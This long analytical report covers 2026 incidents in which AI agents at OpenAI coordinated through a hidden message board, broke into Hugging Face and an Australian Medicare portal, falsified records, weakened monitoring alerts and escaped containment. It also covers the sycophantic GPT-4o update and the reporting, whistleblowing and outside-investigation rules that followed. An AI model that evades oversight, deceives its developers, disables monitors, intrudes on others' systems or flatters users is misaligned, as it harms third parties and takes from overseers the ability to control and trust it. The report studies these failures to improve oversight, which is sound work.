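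Evaluation awareness is a greater worry here, because a model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave the hidden flag alone. The coding simulation is less affected because it used tasks from real work. Astra probably does misbehave less than Sol, since both kinds of evidence support that conclusion and they have different weaknesses, but the size of the difference is uncertain. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

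## Why do recognised warnings fail to stop the work?

In May and June 2026, people at OpenAI saw agents breaking the company's limits, but the agents kept running. In its companion post on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admits that weak escalation of early warning signs contributed to the intrusion. It writes that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but uses the milder "could have" in the technical report it published the same day.

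Neither document explains why staff did not respond earlier, and in August OpenAI was still reviewing the practices involved. Its publications point to five organisational causes, and accident researchers had described versions of most of them decades before.

### Warnings that belong to nobody

OpenAI acknowledged in August that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incident. The message board is an example. In May the agents were writing to it with a login OpenAI had given them, so a security analyst looking for an intruder would not have found one. An alignment researcher would have been interested in the messages, but would not normally read the files in a package store. Each could reasonably have thought someone else was responsible for the board.

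How people classify a warning also affects what they do next. In June, responders traced the scanning to a hacking test, where some scanning is normal. In July they found a compromised server, and the usual remedy is to rebuild it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that the investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different" from what the company knew later. Neither classification prompted anyone to ask why agents from separate tasks were working together.

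### Knowledge that stays inside one team

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings. Hot gas burned through a joint in a booster rocket after its rubber seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan found that specialists knew their own part of the shuttle and each level of management passed a shorter summary up to the next, so the people at the top approved flights without knowing much of what worried the people below. She called this structural secrecy, and found little deliberate concealment. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had found, for example, that senior shuttle managers did not know that a project manager had waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row.

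Structural secrecy describes what happened at OpenAI well. Two groups had seen the message board by the end of June, but the leaders who handled the July breakdown had not heard of it. Nothing published suggests that anyone hid it from them. In one respect OpenAI was worse placed than NASA, which held a formal review before each launch where managers had to certify that their part was ready. OpenAI has not described any such review before it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

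Vaughan's better-known idea, the normalisation of deviance, fits less well. The joint's designers assumed hot gas would not damage the seals. When engineers at NASA and its contractor found damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it, decided the seals had enough margin, and officially accepted the risk. They did much the same after later flights with worse damage, and the amount of damage they considered normal grew.

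This took NASA more than four years of documented decisions. At OpenAI, only 46 days passed between the May sighting and agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and there is no sign that anyone formally accepted the message board as a tolerable risk. Most of the people who mattered apparently never saw the deviation, so they could not have got used to it. AISI is a closer match to NASA, because it had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and kept the arrangement as the models improved.

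Relying on past success is also more dangerous at an AI laboratory than it was in the shuttle programme. The shuttle's seals were much the same on every flight, so a safe flight was at least some evidence about the next. A laboratory's next model is usually more capable than the last, and at OpenAI it could also read what earlier agents had left behind.

### Who may stop a run

According to OpenAI, on-call staff "advised" on Saturday 27 June that stopping the run was not required. It is unclear from that wording who made the decision, or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI later promised to clarify decision rights, which suggests that its staff didn't always know who had the authority to decide.

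The company had senior bodies for safety decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses models and their safeguards and advises the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. These bodies are suited to deciding whether to release a model, but they are much less useful to an engineer who gets a strange alert at the weekend.

Aircraft carrier crews handle warnings differently. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied how US Navy crews launch and land aircraft on a crowded, moving deck with few serious accidents. They found that even the most junior person on deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations in the right circumstances without first asking a superior. The Navy did not punish people whose decision to stop turned out to be wrong.

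Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld retell a case from the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999). A seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation for reporting the loss, even though his mistake had interrupted flight operations.

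A laboratory could copy this practice fairly easily, because stopping a computing job is simpler than diverting aircraft. The crew's judgement would be much harder to copy. Carrier crews learn what normal looks like by repeating the same operations thousands of times, whereas an AI laboratory gets a new model every few months and nobody has much experience of it. A laboratory that stops work can also lose customers to a competitor, a risk the Navy doesn't face when it suspends flying.

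The researchers chose organisations with good safety records and described their habits. Without a comparison group, they could not rule out that some organisations with worse records had the same habits.

### Repairing the symptom

After the breakdown in July, OpenAI blocked the flaw its agents had used, rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests within two days. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, helps explain why such a repair can fail.

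Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily detect. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody understands in time. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, however careful its operators are. He also warned that an added safety device is one more part that can interact with the others.

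Artifactory was complex in this sense: the staff who repaired it as a package service wiped the message board without knowing that it mattered.

The comparison is weaker on coupling. Perrow's own chart grouped research firms with universities as complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators cannot stop and deal with a problem later. A laboratory can usually halt a run and resume from a saved copy of the model. Agents are making laboratories more tightly coupled. At Hugging Face, they went from one server to several clusters in under 13 hours. But nothing technical forced OpenAI to restart its tests on 7 July.

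Applying Perrow's theory here would also excuse too much, because people could understand the interaction. The responders in June had worked out that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared Perrow's theory with the high-reliability research, using the history of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and found Perrow's theory the better guide. That is a reason to doubt that good habits alone will keep agents contained, but it doesn't justify ignoring a warning that staff have already understood.

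### The burden of proof

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that his side had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. He could not quantify his concern and could say only that the cold took the seals "away from goodness" in the data they had.

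The burden of proof matters because stopping and continuing have very different costs. Suppose that pausing a run costs a laboratory $1 million and that letting a real breach continue costs $50 million. Pausing makes sense whenever the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real (1 ÷ 50). If staff may stop only when a breach is more likely than not, they will let the run continue at every probability between 2% and 50%. At 20%, for example, continuing saves the $1 million cost of a pause but carries an expected loss of $10 million.

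In the monitoring example earlier, 44% of the alarms that survived a second review were real. A laboratory that demanded proof of danger could continue working despite every one of them. But only 0.9% of the unreviewed alarms were real, and pausing for each of those would do more harm than good. Once an alarm has passed a reasonable filter, the burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to continue. The example uses invented values for the losses from a pause and a breach. In practice, the main difficulty is that the project bears the losses from a pause immediately, while much of the harm from a breach may fall on others.

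### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already published a detailed account of how favourable metrics outweighed a warning. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

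Before the release, experienced staff tried the model by hand, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process, which had no test for sycophancy.

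The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users'. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

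The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. A sycophantic model flatters users, so the fault itself could have improved the result. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it used the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. If users rated flattery highly, their ratings would have made the model more flattering in training and then improved its A/B results. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on those ratings or on a test that somebody had thought to write. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

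OpenAI started the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could move this quickly partly because users could see the fault and complain about it, whereas a training run inside a laboratory has no users.

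Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. These changes address both the missing category and the burden of proof. But they applied to product releases, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. More than a year after the changes, staff who worried about a test run still had no comparable rule.

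Hindsight makes the testers' warning look somewhat stronger than it was. OpenAI has not said how often testers report that a model feels slightly off before a release that turns out well. If they do so nearly every time, the report is weak evidence of a problem, and the company would do better to ask them exactly what is wrong than to block the release.

### Staff who object

When a warning gets no response, an employee can take it higher or outside the company. Two OpenAI employees took theirs about as high as they could when they emailed top executives about poor monitoring months before the intrusion, a case reported by *The New York Times* and republished in *The Straits Times*.

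The disagreement had spread by 24 November 2026, when Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety.

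An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

The report is based on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people "familiar with the internal debates", who may not all be employees. It contains no test results and doesn't give the number of people who held each view. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. These limits make the report weak evidence about how dangerous the models are, though it is still good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies. Neither company denied the dispute in its reply.

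Some staff who raised objections have left. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. They say that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and that the dismissals are discouraging their former colleagues from speaking. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni denies sharing any company intellectual property.

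Nobody outside the dispute has seen enough evidence to settle it. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report based on AFP, says an OpenAI research manager told staff that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Another researcher, David Robinson, resigned at about the same time and called OpenAI's risk culture inadequate. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could deter colleagues who can't see the evidence from talking to outsiders.

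### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. A developer of frontier models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

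Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter.

The Act leaves out a lot:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who happens to find agents' messages may fall outside it, and so do contractors.
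- A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An employee who saw the message board in May would have struggled to argue that it met this standard.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside safety researchers are not on the list.
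- It does not require anybody to stop the work while the company investigates.

California's general whistleblower law fills some of these gaps, since it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a superior. But a dangerous training run may not break any law. The reporting timetable is also slow, so an anonymous report filed on 26 May might not have reached the directors until after the intrusion.

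OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's safety practices align with the Act and with European rules. OpenAI published it on 28 May, two days after the first internet access through Artifactory and at about the time an internal team noticed that access. The company had written procedures while a real warning was not being acted on.

Outside assessors could give staff another way to raise concerns. In November OpenAI gave four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, access to some internal models and systems. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

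Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also restrict what it can publish. Apollo may use something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, which gives the company some reason not to refuse. An employee who wants to report a concern without the company's knowledge would still find this channel nearly useless.

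### OpenAI's new rules

In August OpenAI set out changes that bear on all five causes, and it has added to them since.

| Cause | What OpenAI changed or promised | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings fit no team's category | Severity triggers for attempts to get round limits, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attacks on others' security | None published; OpenAI was still developing the triggers in August |
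| Knowledge stays in one team | Severe alerts page safety, security and research staff together; a new internal reporting process began in September | No figures on use |
| Decision rights are unclear | Paged responders may end an experiment; OpenAI will specify who takes other decisions | OpenAI has not published the roles |
| Staff repair the symptom and restart | Rules on who approves a restart; safety documentation before frontier training continues | No published case of a refused restart |
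| Whoever wants to stop must prove danger | Staff should pause unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | No figures on pages or pauses |

The most important change is to the burden of proof. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a severe alarm is false. Even if everything works, an hour could therefore pass before anyone stops a run.

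That would sometimes be too slow. On 26 June, agents created two new administrator accounts only 22 minutes after first gaining administrator access. But it would probably have helped on 19 July, when the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

It is less clear that the rule would have worked on 27 June. The alarm was real, so nobody could have shown it to be false. But the 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a person or program has to decide which those are. Responders who regarded scanning as a normal part of a hacking test could have given the alert a lower rating, and the run would have continued. The severity triggers are meant to prevent this by listing the behaviour that requires escalation. This will work only if they are specific enough that a tired engineer cannot easily explain a case away.

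The May sighting would not have started either 30-minute period, because a team noticed the problem without being paged by a monitor. OpenAI says its new protocol will also cover misbehaviour that employees detect. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. That process is more important than it sounds, because people saw the groundwork for the July attack well before any reasoning monitor covered it.

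OpenAI's rules also partly resolve a dilemma that Perrow described. Complex systems need people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tightly coupled ones need fixed procedures set centrally. At OpenAI, the people on the spot may now stop an experiment, but restarting it is supposed to require approval from a specified decision-maker. This resembles the carrier deck, except that OpenAI has not said whether it protects or rewards an engineer whose pause turns out to be unnecessary, who might otherwise hesitate to stop an expensive run again.

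OpenAI now wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which puts a similar burden on the people in charge of the run. In November it added that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. A good review might have caught the decision to resume tests on 7 July if the reviewers had known what happened in May and June.

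The best evidence so far comes from the escape of 20 September, when a monitor caught a model that had reached the internet and OpenAI halted its most capable models. That was a much better response than the one in June. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports a fault in the stopping mechanism itself, and the authority to stop a run is of little use if the mechanism fails.

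Control Room, the 35-second stopping system, addresses that weakness because OpenAI no longer depends on each research team having made its own off switch. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. For that one kind of warning, stopping the work no longer requires the human decision that failed in June.

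OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many severe alerts it has had, how many were false alarms, how many led to a pause and how long each pause took to begin. It could also hold unannounced drills, in which a team stages a breach to see whether the people on call stop the run.

All of these rules depend on someone raising the alarm. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". If an agent disables an alert, nobody is paged and the 30-minute period does not start.

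## When do affected parties and outside investigators learn of a failure?

Hugging Face learned of the July intrusion from its own security records. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites. It learned of the break-in from an email 12 weeks later.

Four dates matter in each case: when the failure happened, when the developer discovered it, when the affected party learned of it, and when the public did.

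| Case (2026) | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | By 24 July | Unclear | 30 July |
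| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Unclear | September |
| Google, Gemini test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed in September |

Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after identifying them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. Most of the delay in its cases arose because the company had not been looking for incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI also waited at least four weeks to disclose the incident after learning of it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

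### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The local time in Canberra was between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June.

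Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. Services Australia still did not know about the breach two weeks later, when OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face.

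OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, at an address where the public can report security flaws. OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password, had read parts of its program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or login details.

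Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox on 11 September, and confirmed the flaw on the 15th. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

The Australian government therefore caused some of the delay itself, and in the tabled messages staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI's four-week delay was potentially more harmful, because the agency had no reason to repair the flaw until the email arrived, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

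Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the start of a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

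Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, which explains the four-week delay. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, which explains why they used a public reporting address. Such an address suits a researcher who has noticed a flaw, but OpenAI's own agent had exploited this one, so the company could reasonably have been expected to telephone.

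OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately, even when it has only partial information. As evidence that this works, Kwon cited a more recent hack involving the New South Wales government, which OpenAI reported to the state within 48 hours. He credited real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when models in training use the internet in ways they should not.

Finding older cases still depends on searching records. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By early October, it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The incidents affected at least five Australian government websites.

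### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same high threshold of casualties or damage as in the Act's whistleblower rules
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
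- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of the cases in the table.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers cybersecurity breaches and sets fixed deadlines for reporting.

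| Law | Deadline | Who must be told | Internal-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | Covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Apparently covered |
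| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disputed |

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company cannot avoid the duty by keeping a model in-house. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

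The European position is less clear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Article 55 applies only once a company has placed a model on the market. That would exclude the internal-only model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But METR attributes about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and the Article makes no exception for a released model that plays a small part. A recital to the Act also suggests that internal use is exempt only if it doesn't affect people's rights. Both arguments for applying the Article are open to dispute.

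Reporting rules cover near misses less well. Three of California's four categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth, deception of the developer, can apply before anybody is hurt, but only if the risk has materially increased, which the company judges for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own records, so OpenAI arguably had a reportable incident. The Medicare agent injured nobody and is not known to have deceived OpenAI, so its break-in probably falls outside the Act.

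An incident with no security breach or measurable harm can fall outside all three regimes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, and the incident does not fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws would not cover such incidents either.

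If all these rules had covered the Medicare breach and their deadlines had run from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day limit on 17 August and California's on 27 August. Each date is at least two weeks before OpenAI's email, but even the earliest is 58 days after the break-in, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make a company discover a breach sooner. Such a deadline may even discourage a company from looking, since a company that leaves its old transcripts unread acquires no duty to report what is in them.

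None of the three regimes requires the affected organisation to be told. Services Australia would have depended on a Californian emergency office or a European regulator to pass the news on. The public might have waited even longer, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures have depended on how it classified each event. It treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. According to SiliconANGLE, it considered the wiki posts another instance of misalignment it had already documented. It confirmed them only after its leaders had known for weeks. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, in which it promised to favour transparency when an event's significance is uncertain. Australia is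 considering a mandatory reporting regime, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. A duty to notify the affected party directly would fill the most obvious gap in existing laws.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

A victim that is notified promptly can learn what happened to it, but finding out why requires access to the developer's records. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the only outsiders known to have had much access to those records were three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research.

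OpenAI first offered the outside investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. It set the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for the last, which was whether the ExploitGym test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was fair, but it was also the one most likely to produce an answer that suited the company. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well the company had investigated and repaired the damage.

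The outside researchers also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The outside researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but could not search the company's systems themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from the general terms of the work. It limited verbatim quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR kept one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text does not acknowledge. METR stated that OpenAI had not.

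The return visits gave METR many more transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added an overlapping set of 1,196, which came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have based its conclusions on about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually saw.

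Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. If a typical transcript ran to two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check the summary, reported that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR caught no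 outright lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. A model from another company could have done the same reading without reviewing the conduct of its own copies, although it would have made its own errors.

Critics object that none of this is independent. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions with METR, supplied the evidence and could edit the result, and METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. They argue that OpenAI therefore gets credit for more outside scrutiny than it faced.

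METR took no payment. It accepted free computing credits but used them up on the investigation, so they look like a minor conflict of interest compared with its need for future access. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its substantive claims and regards the exercise as a strong precedent.

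The findings support METR, since a report that describes hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack and falsifying records is hardly a whitewash. The critics have a stronger case about the questions that were excluded. The alert of 27 June fell within the permitted dates, but whether OpenAI handled it properly was out of scope.

### What aviation does differently

The day before it agreed to these terms, METR published a proposal for a more thorough process. Companies would log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones.

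Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had strengthened the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with it. According to The Decoder, researchers would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In August it had the transcripts, some of the interviews and access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model or the training data.

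Aviation has worked this way for decades, except that the airline or manufacturer doesn't have to agree to an investigation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires a state to investigate accidents on its territory. The investigators control the wreckage and the flight recorders, and their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The rules also cover serious incidents, where an accident nearly happened, which most AI reporting laws leave out.

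In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel companies to hand over evidence. It relies on the manufacturer's engineers for technical help, much as METR relied on OpenAI's, but excludes them from deciding the probable cause. Under METR's proposal, investigators would still depend on the company to grant access voluntarily.

The comparison with aviation is limited because an aircraft's wreckage contains few trade secrets, while the evidence about a model includes the training methods that a laboratory most wants to hide from competitors. An NTSB for AI would need secure premises, a lot of computing power, and staff whom the laboratories are also trying to hire.

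Even investigators with legal power may not learn the full extent of a failure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. His complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office counts at least 80 incidents, and the complaint says the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem.

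A company that expects to be sued has good reason to give investigators as little as it can. American law reduces this problem in aviation by barring the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. AI investigations have no comparable protection, so anything OpenAI lets METR publish may end up in a complaint like Bonta's.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

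OpenAI had already tried a small version of this between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI's devices, while they were on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

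The four assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November have wider access, but each has a limited task.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
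| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Some terms have improved since the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo started in mid-November, its work will run into March 2027.

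The four firms still have far less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, Boise State Public Radio reports. An outsider might have learned from those messages what the team that saw agents online in May did next. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

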